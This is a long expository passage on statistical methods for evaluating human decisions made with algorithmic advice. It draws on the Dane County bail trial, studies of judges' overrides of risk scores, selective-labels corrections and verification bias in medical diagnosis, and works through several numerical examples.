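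The method does not require researchers to know why a judge made a decision. A judge may react to a defendant's manner or to a lawyer's remark, neither of which is in any database. Many other methods fail when such unrecorded information also predicts misconduct, but this one compares whole groups of cases, so researchers don't have to match a released person with a similar one who received bail. Researchers can also use it where nobody randomised the advice, but they must then assume that, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, chance determined which ones came with advice. Other methods for past records use differences between lenient and strict judges.

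### Why the difference is known when neither error rate is

Suppose a trial has 1,000 cases in each group, with the following results.

| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, misconduct (false negatives) | 140 | 110 | −30 |
| Released, no misconduct (true negatives) | 560 | 540 | −20 |
| Bail set (outcome after release unknown) | 300 | 350 | +50 |

Let M be the number of people in each group who would commit misconduct if released. M is unknown, but randomisation makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. The other 1,000 − M people would behave well. Without advice, the judge released 560 of them and set bail for the rest, which gives 440 − M false positives. With advice, the judge released 540 of them, which gives 460 − M false positives, an increase of 20 whatever the value of M.

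False negatives fell by 30 and false positives rose by 20, so the judge made 10 fewer errors per 1,000 cases, which lowered the error rate by one percentage point. The next table shows the error rates for several values of M. M must be at least 140, because 140 released people in the group without advice committed misconduct, and at most 440, because 560 people in that group behaved well.

| M | Error rate without advice | Error rate with advice | Difference |
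|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 44% | 43% | −1 point |
| 290 | 29% | 28% | −1 point |
| 440 | 14% | 13% | −1 point |

We cannot tell from the data whether the judge is wrong in one case out of seven or in almost half of them, but the effect of the advice is the same in every row.

For the general result, let FN, TN and FP be the shares of all cases that are false negatives, true negatives and false positives. TN + FP is the share of people who would behave well after release, which is the same in both groups. Therefore:

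FP with advice − FP without advice = TN without advice − TN with advice

The right-hand side contains only released people, so researchers can calculate it. If c is the cost of a false positive relative to that of a false negative, the effect of the advice is:

Change in the cost of errors = (FN with advice − FN without advice) + c × (TN without advice − TN with advice)

This is Theorem 1 of the paper. In the published article, the equation for false positives in the paragraph before the theorem has a reversed sign, but the theorem is correct.

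The calculation amounts to giving each case a score: 1 for a release followed by misconduct, −c for a release without misconduct, and 0 for bail. With c = 1, the average score in the example is −0.42 without advice and −0.43 with it. The difference of −0.01 is the change in the error rate, although neither average can be interpreted on its own.

That difference is small compared with chance variation. With 1,000 cases per group, the 95% margin of error is about ±6 percentage points, and reducing it to ±1 point would take about 38,000 cases per group. Ben-Michael and colleagues reduce the margin by adjusting for recorded characteristics, such as age, charges and previous convictions.

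### Comparing misconduct among released people

A simpler study might compare only the people the judge released. Without advice, 140 of 700 (20%) committed misconduct. With advice, 110 of 650 (17%) did. This apparent three-point improvement leaves out the 50 additional people who received bail.

Of those 50, 30 would have committed misconduct and 20 would not. If both kinds of error count equally, setting bail for more people reduces errors only if more than half of the additional people would have committed misconduct. But it lowers the misconduct rate among released people whenever the additional people are riskier than the average person released, which here means that more than 20% of them would have committed misconduct. If only 20 of the 50 would have done so, the rate would still have fallen, to 18%, although the judge would have made 10 more errors than without advice.

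Whether the advice helped also depends on how bad each type of error is. With 30 fewer false negatives and 20 more false positives per 1,000 cases, total harm changes by −30 + 20c, where c is the harm of a false positive relative to that of a false negative. The advice helps only if c is below 1.5. Someone who considers needless bail twice as bad as releasing a person who commits a crime would conclude from the same data that the advice did harm. Researchers can report the range of c for which the advice helps, but choosing a value for c is a value judgement.

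### Whether the judge followed the advice when it was right

The total effect does not show which advice the judge followed well. To find out, researchers can split both groups by the AI's recommendation, which they know even when the judge did not see it. Suppose the AI recommends release in 600 cases and bail in 400.

| AI's recommendation | Advice shown? | Released | Misconduct | No misconduct | Bail set |
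|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release (600 cases) | No | 540 | 70 | 470 | 60 |
| Release (600 cases) | Yes | 570 | 80 | 490 | 30 |
| Bail (400 cases) | No | 160 | 70 | 90 | 240 |
| Bail (400 cases) | Yes | 80 | 30 | 50 | 320 |

Seeing a recommendation of bail leads the judge to release 80 fewer people. Forty of them would have committed misconduct and 40 would not, so the judge gains nothing by following this advice. Seeing a recommendation of release leads the judge to release 30 more people, of whom 20 behave well and 10 do not. The net gain of 10 cases therefore comes entirely from advice to release, although the judge becomes stricter overall.

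We can calculate the reliance rates from the same table if we also assume that seeing the advice never makes the judge decide against it. The 80 people are then all cases in which the judge would have chosen release without advice but switched to bail after seeing it. Without advice, the judge released 160 people against the hidden recommendation of bail. The recommendation was wrong for 90 of them, and the judge would switch in 40 of those cases, so the over-reliance rate for advice to set bail is 40/90, or 44%. The recommendation was right for the other 70, and the judge would switch in 40 of those cases, so the RAIR is 40/70, or 57%.

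In the earlier loan example, a case had no label if the decision-maker switched to refusing the loan. Randomising the advice avoids this problem because the cases without advice show what happens when the decision-maker does not switch.

For all advice together, the over-reliance rate is between 38% and 50%, and RAIR is between 50% and 67%. These are ranges because the judge alone set bail for 60 people whom the AI would have released, and some of their outcomes remain unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues do not calculate these rates. Randomisation does not guarantee the additional assumption. A judge who distrusts the AI might violate it by sometimes releasing a person because the AI recommended bail.

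### Bounds for the AI alone

A county might also want to know whether the AI would do better without the judge. The AI did not decide alone in any group in the trial, so the data give only bounds on the difference, meaning the lowest and highest values consistent with what the researchers observed.

The judge and the AI can differ in accuracy only in cases where they disagree. Without seeing the advice, the judge released 160 people for whom the AI recommended bail. Of these, 70 committed misconduct, so the AI was right, and 90 did not, so the judge was right. The AI therefore made 20 more errors than the judge in these cases. The judge also set bail for 60 people whom the AI would have released, and nobody saw how they would have behaved if released. If none of the 60 would have committed misconduct, the AI would make 40 fewer errors than the judge overall. If all 60 would have, it would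 make 80 more. In the group without advice, the AI's error rate is therefore between 4 percentage points lower and 8 percentage points higher than the judge's.

Data from the group with advice narrow this range. The judge released 570 of the 600 people when shown the AI's recommendation to release them. Eighty of those released committed misconduct, so between 80 and 110 of the 600 would do so if all were released. In the group without advice, 70 of the equivalent 600 people committed misconduct after release, so between 10 and 40 of the 60 who received bail would have done so if released. The AI alone would then make between 20 fewer and 40 more errors than the unaided judge, a difference of −2 to +4 points.

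To write this as a formula, let m be the number of people who would commit misconduct among those for whom the AI recommends release. Let FN be the judge's false negatives, k the number of people the judge released although the AI recommended bail, and j the number for whom the judge set bail although the AI recommended release. Then:

AI's error cost − judge's error cost = (1 + c)(m − FN) + c(k − j)

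Only m is unknown. It is at least 80, the larger of the two observed counts of people with misconduct in this group, and at most 600 − 490 = 110, the group's total minus the larger observed count without misconduct. With c = 1, the formula gives 2(80 − 140) + (160 − 60) = −20 when m is 80 and 2(110 − 140) + (160 − 60) = +40 when m is 110. For the judge who sees the advice, it gives −10 and +50, so the AI alone would differ from the aided judge by between −1 and +5 points.

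These are the bounds in Theorem 3, apart from an adjustment for recorded characteristics, which can narrow them. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that they are sharp, meaning no narrower range is possible without further assumptions or data.

Bounding the difference between the two error rates directly is much more informative than bounding each rate and comparing the results. With the data in the table, the unaided judge's error rate could be anywhere from 16% to 43% and the AI's from 17% to 44%, so the ranges overlap almost completely. But the two rates move together, because if more of the people for whom both the judge and the AI chose bail were dangerous, both rates would be lower by the same amount.

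The comparison also depends on how bad each type of error is. In the example, the AI alone would cause 30 to 60 fewer false negatives than the unaided judge and 40 to 70 more false positives. The AI alone is certainly worse than the judge if a false positive is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false negative, and certainly better if it is less than 0.43 times as bad. Between those values, we can't tell from the data which is better.

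### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, the advice came from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system much simpler than most current AI. It uses a person's age and nine factors about their criminal history to score their risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these scores with local policy to recommend release or cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, each randomly assigned to have the recommendation shown to the judge or withheld. The following counts come from an earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

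| | Recommendation not shown | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released, PSA recommended release | 510 | 543 |
| Judge set bail, PSA recommended bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge released, PSA recommended bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge set bail, PSA recommended release | 89 | 70 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The recommendations influenced the judges. When the PSA recommended bail, judges set it in 52% of cases if they saw the recommendation and 43% if they did not. When it recommended release, they released 89% of people if they saw the recommendation and 85% if they did not. Overall, seeing the recommendations raised the judges' agreement with them by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. It changed which people the judges released but had little effect on the total, which was 705 in each group.

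With new crimes as the outcome, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the advice made no statistically significant difference to the decisions' error rate, false negatives or false positives. The result held for the whole sample and separately for white, non-white, male and female defendants. The earlier version of the paper reports the same for missed court dates and new violent crimes.

Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the estimates as relatively precise, but the trial's two groups were slightly smaller than those in the worked example, where the margin of error was six points before any adjustment. The result is good evidence against a large improvement but weak evidence against a gain of one or two points.

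They also examined overrides by analysing the two kinds of recommendation separately, as in the table of 600 and 400 cases above. If seeing the PSA had helped the judges choose when to override it, they would have chosen better whom to release when it recommended bail, and whom to impose bail on when it recommended release. Neither analysis showed a statistically significant improvement. This does not mean that most overrides were wrong, because the analysis measures whether seeing the recommendation changed the quality of the judges' decisions. A judge whose disagreements with the PSA were usually correct, with or without seeing it, would produce the same result.

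### The algorithm alone and a language model

The PSA recommended bail in 36% of cases, while the judges set it in about 25%. The bounds show that following the PSA in every case would have produced substantially more false positives than the judges' own decisions. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant.

Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the PSA alone was less accurate than the judges, but for new crimes this depends on how false positives are weighted against false negatives. The judges alone did clearly better when a false positive was weighted at least 1.78 times as heavily as a false negative. Below that ratio, including at equal weights, the overall comparison was inconclusive. For non-white defendants, the PSA alone had a significantly higher error rate even at equal weights. It did not do clearly better than the judges at any ratio between 0.01 and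 100.

In the earlier version of the paper, the corresponding thresholds were 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent crimes, so the case against the PSA was strongest for violent crimes. Only 5% of people went on to commit a violent crime, so nearly every recommendation of bail counts as a false positive for this outcome, and the PSA recommended bail more often than the judges set it.

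The same method can evaluate a decision rule that nobody used in the trial, as long as researchers can calculate what it would have recommended in each case. To show this, Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama3, an openly available language model, the information behind the PSA's scores. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, described the risks of needless jail and of misconduct, and asked it to choose between release and bail. Llama3 was also stricter than the judges. It produced substantially more false positives than they did, both overall and in every subgroup, but there was generally no significant difference in false negatives.

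The comparison tests one older model, Llama3, with one set of instructions. The model also had less information than the judges, who could hear from the defendant and the lawyers. The instructions did not specify when each risk was "too high", so different wording might have made the model more lenient. The comparison therefore shows the method's flexibility more than it shows whether language models could make good bail decisions.

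Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for rules about when to show judges the PSA. For new crimes, the best rule showed it only when the defendant had fairly high scores and a warning for violent crime, and its estimated error rate was one percentage point lower than if judges never saw the PSA. In the earlier version of the paper, an opposite rule, which showed the PSA only at lower scores, did almost as well (0.9 points), and for missed court dates such a rule did much better. The study used the same cases to choose the rules and to estimate their benefit, which tends to exaggerate the benefit, and the results are too unstable to guide a court.

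### How far the trial supports its conclusions

The analysis used interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues call the results an illustration of the method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results. Court commissioners, whom Ben-Michael and colleagues call judges, moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, for example, releases fell from 58% to 45%, mainly because commissioners more often set bail of $500 or less.

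These changes in decisions did not lead to significant changes in misconduct, days in jail or racial fairness. New crimes followed in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. These results agree with the interim finding of little benefit but do not test it directly, because Griffin and colleagues compare rates of misconduct, not rates of wrong decisions. If bail had prevented many crimes, a judge could have reduced misconduct by setting it more often, including for people who did not need it.

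The advice in the trial may also have affected outcomes in ways other than through the commissioner's decision. Griffin and colleagues report that prosecutors and defence lawyers saw the PSA whenever the commissioner did. A defence lawyer who sees a high score might take more care to remind a client about court dates. The PSA's recommendations also covered how closely the county should supervise people after release, and commissioners could order monitoring or drug tests. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted only the choice between release and cash bail, so people released in the two groups may have faced different supervision or conditions.

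In the worked example, suppose the advice led to closer supervision, which prevented misconduct by 20 released people. Under ordinary supervision, 130 of the 650 people released with advice would have committed misconduct and 520 would not. Compared with the group without advice, the judge would have made 10 fewer false negatives but 40 more false positives. This is a loss of three points, but the study would report a gain of one point. The county would have benefited from the supervision, even though the judge's choice of whom to release would have become worse.

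Spillover is also possible, because the same judges handled cases with and without the PSA. If they learned the PSA's approach and applied it to all their cases, the trial would understate the PSA's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite earlier evidence from the trial that is consistent with no spillover, and they used only first arrests to make it less likely. This restriction keeps a defendant's earlier hearing from affecting a later one, but it does not stop judges from learning the PSA's approach.

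The bail decision also doesn't fully determine who stays in jail. Some people pay cash bail and leave, while some who are given a signature bond stay in jail because immigration officials or another authority want to hold them. A person in jail has little opportunity to commit a new crime in the county, so giving them a signature bond counts as a correct decision whatever they would have done if free. The error rates therefore describe how well judges chose between cash bail and a signature bond, not how well they identified dangerous people. The rates also depend on the accuracy of the misconduct records and on the judges, police and defendants of a single county.

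### When bail makes no difference

Scoring decisions only against behaviour after release treats bail as correct for everyone who would commit misconduct after release, even those who would also commit it after paying bail. To distinguish them from people whose misconduct bail would prevent, researchers need both potential outcomes for each person. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of the Dane County trial, divides people into principal strata, groups defined by what would happen under each decision.

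| Stratum | If the judge releases them | If the judge sets bail | Correct decision by behaviour after release | Would bail prevent misconduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventable | Misconduct | No misconduct | Bail | Yes |
| Risky | Misconduct | Misconduct | Bail | No |
| Safe | No misconduct | No misconduct | Release | No |

Imai and colleagues then estimate how the advice changes decisions within each stratum. Useful advice would lead judges to set bail more often for preventable cases and less often for safe ones. For risky cases, the right decision depends on what bail is for, because setting it achieves nothing if its only purpose is to prevent misconduct.

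Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of people in Dane County would commit misconduct if released but not if bail were set. They suggest that this may be one reason the PSA had no effect on misconduct, and that another may be the PSA's limited ability to predict who would commit it, but they are not certain of either explanation.

With a new-crime rate of 27%, an estimate of 5% implies that bail would deter roughly one in five of those who would otherwise offend. In the worked example, 50 additional people received bail after the judge saw the advice, and 30 of them would have committed misconduct if released without bail. If the same proportion applies, bail would stop only six of those 30. The one-point gain in accuracy would then mean six cases of prevented misconduct and 44 people who had to find bail money without any effect on their behaviour, 24 because they would commit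 misconduct anyway and 20 because they were safe.

Since no record contains both potential outcomes, estimating the strata requires stronger assumptions than comparing error rates. The table, for instance, omits people who would commit misconduct only if the judge set bail, perhaps because they lost their job after a few days in jail. Even if there are no such people, randomising the advice is not enough to estimate the size of each stratum. Researchers could estimate it if they had recorded everything that affects both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour, but judges often know things that are not in the records. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid assuming that the records include all these factors by scoring only behaviour after release, so their method cannot distinguish the six people whom bail would have stopped from the 24 whom it would not have stopped.

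## Missing outcomes in records of past decisions

Most courts, banks and hospitals have never randomised the advice they show. They have records of what the AI recommended, what a person decided and, in some cases, what happened next. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on the method behind the Dane County trial, D'Amour (2025) notes that such data come from the decision system researchers want to improve.

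These records seldom include an initial decision, so researchers usually can't calculate the over-reliance rate or RAIR. They can study overrides, final decisions that differ from the advice, and ask whether following the advice would have turned out better. For bail, they can answer this only for the people whom the judge released.

### Why recorded features cannot fill the gap

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, with the same age, charge and criminal history, and the AI recommends releasing all of them. The judge releases 60, of whom six commit misconduct, and detains the other 40. An obvious way to fill in the missing outcomes of the detained defendants is to predict them from the outcomes of similar people. Since 10% of the released defendants committed misconduct, this predicts that about four of the 40 detained would have too, so the other 36 overrides look like mistakes.

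But the judge may have detained some of the 40 because of a threat that a police officer mentioned but nobody entered in the database. Suppose 12 of them would have committed misconduct. The prediction then misses two-thirds of the correct overrides. A more powerful model would do no better, because it would learn from the same files.

The prediction assumes that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among people with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is on record is unrelated to what the outcome would be. In a study of overrides, this assumes the answer to the question being studied, because it implies that whatever the judge knew beyond the file was useless for predicting how people would behave. The error can also favour the judge. A judge who reacts to a defendant's clothes or accent may detain safer people than those released, and the prediction would then overstate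 the number of correct overrides.

The usual corrections also assume that every kind of case has some chance of having a recorded outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because people always decide the same way in cases they find obvious. If no judge releases defendants accused of a third armed robbery, the records contain no similar person whose outcome could stand in for the missing one. Researchers can look for this problem by listing the combinations of features that rarely or never lead to release. They can't test the missing-at-random assumption from one judge's records, but they can learn more by comparing judges.

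### Contraction

A court's records are lopsided in a useful way. If an algorithm would detain someone the judge released, the records already show what that person did. An outcome is missing only if the algorithm would release someone the judge detained. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduced a method called contraction, which starts with a lenient decision-maker's releases and only takes people away:

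1. Find the most lenient judge. Suppose this judge released 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 committed misconduct.
2. Choose a stricter judge for comparison, such as one who released 80 of 100.
3. Rank the lenient judge's 90 releases by the algorithm's risk score, and detain the riskiest on paper until 80 remain.
4. Count the misconduct among the remaining 80. If seven of the 10 people removed had committed misconduct, 11 of the 80 did, or 13.8%.
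5. Compare this with the stricter judge's result. If 12 of that judge's 80 releases committed misconduct, the rate was 15%.

Every outcome in this calculation is on record, so it doesn't matter if the judges had information that the files lack. But the method does require cases to have been assigned to judges at random, or nearly so. If the lenient judge mostly heard minor charges, the algorithm would look good because it started with safer defendants. If defendants' ages, charges or previous convictions differ between judges, the assignment may not have been random.

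Contraction cannot evaluate an algorithm at a release rate higher than the most lenient judge's, which is 90% here. It also evaluates the algorithm only on that judge's cases. With 100 cases per judge, the difference of 1.2 points in the example has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. Reducing the margin to one point would take nearly 12,000 cases per judge.

Another limitation is that the 80 people left are not necessarily those the algorithm would release if it decided alone, since the lenient judge has already detained 10. Suppose the algorithm would release four of those 10 and detain 14 of the 90 people the judge released, and that eight of those 14 committed misconduct. The algorithm would then release 76 people with 10 recorded cases of misconduct, plus four people whose behaviour is unknown. Its misconduct rate would be between 12.5% and 17.5%, so it could be lower or higher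 than the stricter judge's 15%. Researchers should therefore report how many of the lenient judge's detainees the algorithm would have released.

### Extrapolating across judges

With data on many judges, researchers can estimate what would happen if judges released everyone the algorithm would release. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) does this with 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, from October 2016 to March 2020. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same main finding.

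The city's algorithm adds up points for a person's age, criminal history and current charges. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention only for people with the highest new-arrest score, who make up about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release. Angelova and colleagues count anyone who left jail before trial, including those who paid bail, as released. They count either a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct.

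Two features of this court make the study easier to interpret. Judges rotate through shifts, so among people arrested at the same time and place, which judge hears a case is largely random. The law also allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they cannot justify an override by another goal, such as leniency towards the young.

For each judge, Angelova and colleagues calculate:

Effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

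Both rates are shares of released people. The measure is zero for a judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends but chooses them in the algorithm's order of risk. It therefore does not count overrides that reflect only a preference for more or fewer releases. It is positive if the judge ranks people less accurately than the algorithm and negative if the judge is more accurate.

The records show the judge's misconduct rate directly. The algorithm's rate has to be estimated, because it is the average for everyone below a certain risk score, including people whom judges detained. Suppose three judges released 80%, 90% and 95% of the people below that score, and 12%, 13% and 13.5% of those they released committed misconduct. The rate rises by one point for every 10-point rise in releases, so a straight line through the three judges reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%. The estimate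 for the algorithm is therefore 14%, because it would release everyone below the score.

Angelova and colleagues fit such a line through all 62 judges, after adjusting for differences between shifts. They repeat this for a series of score cutoffs, at which the algorithm would release between just under 70% and 100% of defendants. They then join the results to obtain a rate for each judge's level of leniency, and estimate the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm. This estimate allows for chance variation, which would otherwise make some judges who heard few cases appear very good or very bad.

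### What the judges' overrides achieved

According to these estimates, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, with a standard error of about six points. Judges' discretion raised misconduct among released people by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, but the standard error for this estimate is 14 points, so the true share could be below half.

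These percentages are shares of judges, not of individual overrides. A judge could make many good overrides and still do worse than the algorithm by making more bad ones. The study also can't show whether judges would have decided better or worse without the advice, or how often they followed it when it was wrong.

The comparison with random release depends on an estimate of what detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody observed. Among released defendants, 15.9% committed misconduct, but the extrapolation gives only 14.7% for all defendants. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those detained would have committed misconduct, a lower rate than among those released. That figure is very uncertain because a standard error of one point in the estimate for all defendants becomes about six points for the 17% who were detained. When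 Angelova and colleagues use a curve that gives more weight to nearby judges, the estimate for all defendants falls to 13.5%, which implies a rate of only about 2% for those detained. That is hard to believe, since judges tended to detain people with more previous arrests and convictions. The claim that most judges do worse than random release is therefore weaker than the claim that most do worse than the algorithm.

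Angelova and colleagues also tested whether the judges were pursuing a different goal. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new violent crimes. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The share was at least 74% in every subgroup they examined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. The share was 95% against a more sophisticated algorithm of a type that Kleinberg and colleagues had developed.

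Luck does not seem to explain the differences between judges. Angelova and colleagues took the 54 judges with enough cases and estimated each judge's performance separately in the first and second half of those cases. Judges predicted from the first half to be one point worse than the algorithm were, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second half.

More and less accurate judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for people with similar recorded features, so the override rate is a poor measure of the quality of the overrides. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The less accurate judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither feature predicted misconduct well. Their release rate also fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after they heard a case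 in which an unrelated defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release. The more accurate judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and it depends on a noisy division of the judges into two groups.

### Judges who differ in skill as well as leniency

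Fitting a line to data from several judges is easiest to justify if they all rank defendants in the same order and differ only in how many they release. Economists call this condition monotonicity. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu have questioned it for decision-makers who are assigned cases at random, because those decision-makers may also differ in skill.

In the example with three judges, suppose the strictest judge recognises risk so poorly that the people this judge releases are no safer than average. The true average is 14%, so this judge has a misconduct rate of 14% at a release rate of 80%. A more skilled judge has a misconduct rate of 13% at a release rate of 90%. A line through these two judges reaches 12% at a release rate of 100%, two percentage points below the true average. The algorithm would then look better than it is, and some judges would wrongly appear to do worse than the algorithm.

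If judges differed only in leniency, those who released more people should have seen higher misconduct rates. Across the 62 judges in the city's records, misconduct rates did not rise with release rates, which suggests that the judges' skill varies considerably.

Angelova and colleagues reply that their method requires only that the average relationship between release rates and misconduct continues up to a release rate of 100%, not that judges are equally skilled. Differences in skill do not bias the estimate if good judges are as common among strict judges as among lenient ones, and they report that the better judges were spread evenly across the range of release rates. This is some reassurance, but they used the same extrapolation to identify the better judges.

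A more convincing reply is that skill matters less as the release rate approaches 100%, because the judge detains fewer people. If a judge releases 98% of defendants and 14% of those commit misconduct, the rate for all defendants must be between 13.7% and 15.7%, however skilled the judge is. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis, extrapolating only to the release rate of the most lenient judge at each score cutoff and allowing any outcome for the people still detained at that rate. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. For the lower risk scores, there was generally a judge who had released everyone. The check reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because it still uses the line to estimate the most lenient judge's result.

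Extrapolation is least reliable when no judge releases nearly everyone, when straight and curved lines fitted to the data give different estimates, or when strict and lenient judges differ in experience or training. A hospital with four doctors, none of whom tests more than half of the patients, could not use extrapolation.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Researchers without a group of decision-makers who handle comparable cases can still calculate bounds by letting the missing outcomes take any value, but the bounds are often too wide to be useful. When Angelova and colleagues did this without using the differences between judges, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

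Sensitivity analysis looks for a middle way by asking how much the unrecorded information would have to matter before a conclusion changed. Take a group of people with the same recorded features. Let m be the misconduct rate among those the judge released, and q the rate there would have been among those the judge detained. Filling in the outcomes from recorded features assumes that q = m, while the bounds allow q to be anything from 0 to 1. Researchers can instead choose a number Γ (gamma) and assume that the odds of misconduct in the two groups differ by at most that factor:

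1/Γ ≤ [q / (1 − q)] / [m / (1 − m)] ≤ Γ

In the example of 100 identical files, the judge released 60 people, of whom 10% committed misconduct, and detained 40 against the AI's advice. The odds of misconduct among released people were therefore one to nine.

| Largest allowed difference in odds (Γ) | Detained people who would have committed misconduct | Correct overrides, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
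| 1 (missing at random) | 10% | 4 |
| 2 | 5% to 18% | 2 to 7 |
| 5 | 2% to 36% | 1 to 14 |
| 9 | 1% to 50% | 0 to 20 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 0 to 40 |

More than half of the overrides were mistakes unless the judge's unrecorded information raised the odds of misconduct more than ninefold. Researchers can assess whether an effect that large is plausible by comparing it with the effects of recorded features. If the strongest recorded feature, such as a previous failure to appear, triples the odds, an unrecorded one is unlikely to raise them ninefold. This comparison cannot settle the question, because a judge who has just read a threatening letter may have stronger information than anything in the database.

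Data from a second judge can replace part of the judgement. Suppose chance assigned another 100 people with the same file to a more lenient judge, who released 90, and 12 of them committed misconduct. Between 12 and 22 of every 100 such people would therefore commit misconduct if released. Six of the people the first judge released committed misconduct, so between six and 16 of the 40 that judge detained would have done so if released. Apart from chance variation, this range excludes the missing-at-random answer of four and shows, without any assumption about Γ, that at least 24 of the 40 overrides were mistakes.

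Bounds of this type also apply to algorithms. According to Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Rambachan and colleagues bound an algorithm's performance under various assumptions about how cases came to have recorded outcomes. Liu and colleagues instead ask whether any other algorithm with the same information could be more accurate for two groups of people without treating them less equally. The fairness–accuracy frontier is the set of results that no alternative can improve on in this way.

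Missing outcomes make the accuracy of an algorithm and of every alternative to it uncertain. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers must assume the same missing outcomes for all of them, rather than, for example, assuming that detained people were dangerous when scoring one algorithm and harmless when scoring another. They derive a test that requires no assumption about why outcomes are missing. The test applies when accuracy is measured by the share of wrong classifications and fairness by how equally the algorithm makes each decision in the two groups. If an algorithm that gives yes-or-no answers fails the test, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

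Two recommendations can sometimes be ranked with certainty even when some outcomes are missing. Suppose judges released 90 of 100 people with a certain kind of file, and 80 of those released behaved well. An algorithm that recommends detaining all 100 is wrong at least 80 times. Recommending release for all of them would be wrong at most 20 times, even if all 10 detained people were dangerous. The measure of fairness depends only on the decisions, so missing outcomes don't affect it.

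If outcomes are missing at random, Liu and colleagues can estimate the whole frontier, with confidence intervals, for any measure of accuracy or fairness. They describe the paper as preliminary and are still developing software and applications to real data. Their method evaluates algorithms rather than the people who use them. A county could use it to find out whether its algorithm's advice could be better for everyone, but not whether its judges chose the right recommendations to override.

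### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers faced the same problem long before courts used algorithms. Sometimes only a biopsy, an operation or an invasive scan can show whether a patient has a disease, and doctors order these procedures mainly for patients who already seem ill. Begg and Greenes showed in 1983 that this selection distorts estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy, which is known as verification bias.

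Suppose radiologists read scans from 1,000 patients and call 200 positive. Surgeons biopsy all 200 of those patients, but only 80 of the 800 with negative readings.

| Reading | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found | Estimated disease among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Negative | 800 | 80 | 4 | 40 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whose reading was positive. Among the biopsied patients it is 100/104, or 96%. But 4 of the 80 biopsied patients with negative readings (5%) had the disease, and at that rate about 40 of all 800 patients with negative readings did. The corrected sensitivity is 100/140, or 71%. Specificity, the share of healthy patients whose reading was negative, is only 43% among biopsied patients (76/176), because so few healthy patients with negative readings had a biopsy. After correction it rises to 88% (760/860).

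The correction weights biopsied patients as an audit would if it checked some groups more often than others, so each of the four diseased patients with negative readings counts as 10. This again assumes that outcomes are missing at random, because it treats the 80 biopsied patients as typical of all 800 with negative readings. If surgeons chose the 80 because of lumps that the records do not mention, the other 720 were probably healthier. If only 1% of those 720 had the disease, sensitivity would be 90%.

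The corrected figure also depends on only four patients. Even if surgeons had chosen the 80 at random, finding four cases among them would be compatible with a sensitivity from about 50% to 90%. A hospital can address both weaknesses by following up more patients with negative readings, chosen at random, if a safe enough test exists. Where a biopsy would be too dangerous, the hospital may be able to check those patients' later diagnoses instead.

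### When advice decides which errors appear

AI advice complicates the correction because it can change which patients have a biopsy. Suppose 100 patients have cancer, a radiologist initially recognises it in all of them, and the AI wrongly advises that there is none. The radiologist accepts this advice for 50 patients and rejects it for the other 50, so the true over-reliance rate is 50%. Surgeons biopsy every patient with a positive final reading and 10% of those with a negative one. They find all 50 cancers where the radiologist rejected the advice, but only five where the radiologist accepted it. A study of only the biopsied patients would report an over-reliance rate of 5/55, or 9%.

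Now suppose the AI wrongly reports cancer in 100 healthy patients whom the radiologist had initially cleared, and the radiologist again accepts the advice half the time. Surgeons biopsy all 50 patients for whom the radiologist accepted the advice, but only five of the others. The measured over-reliance rate is 50/55, or 91%. The radiologist behaved the same way in both situations, but patients who had no biopsy are missing from both calculations.

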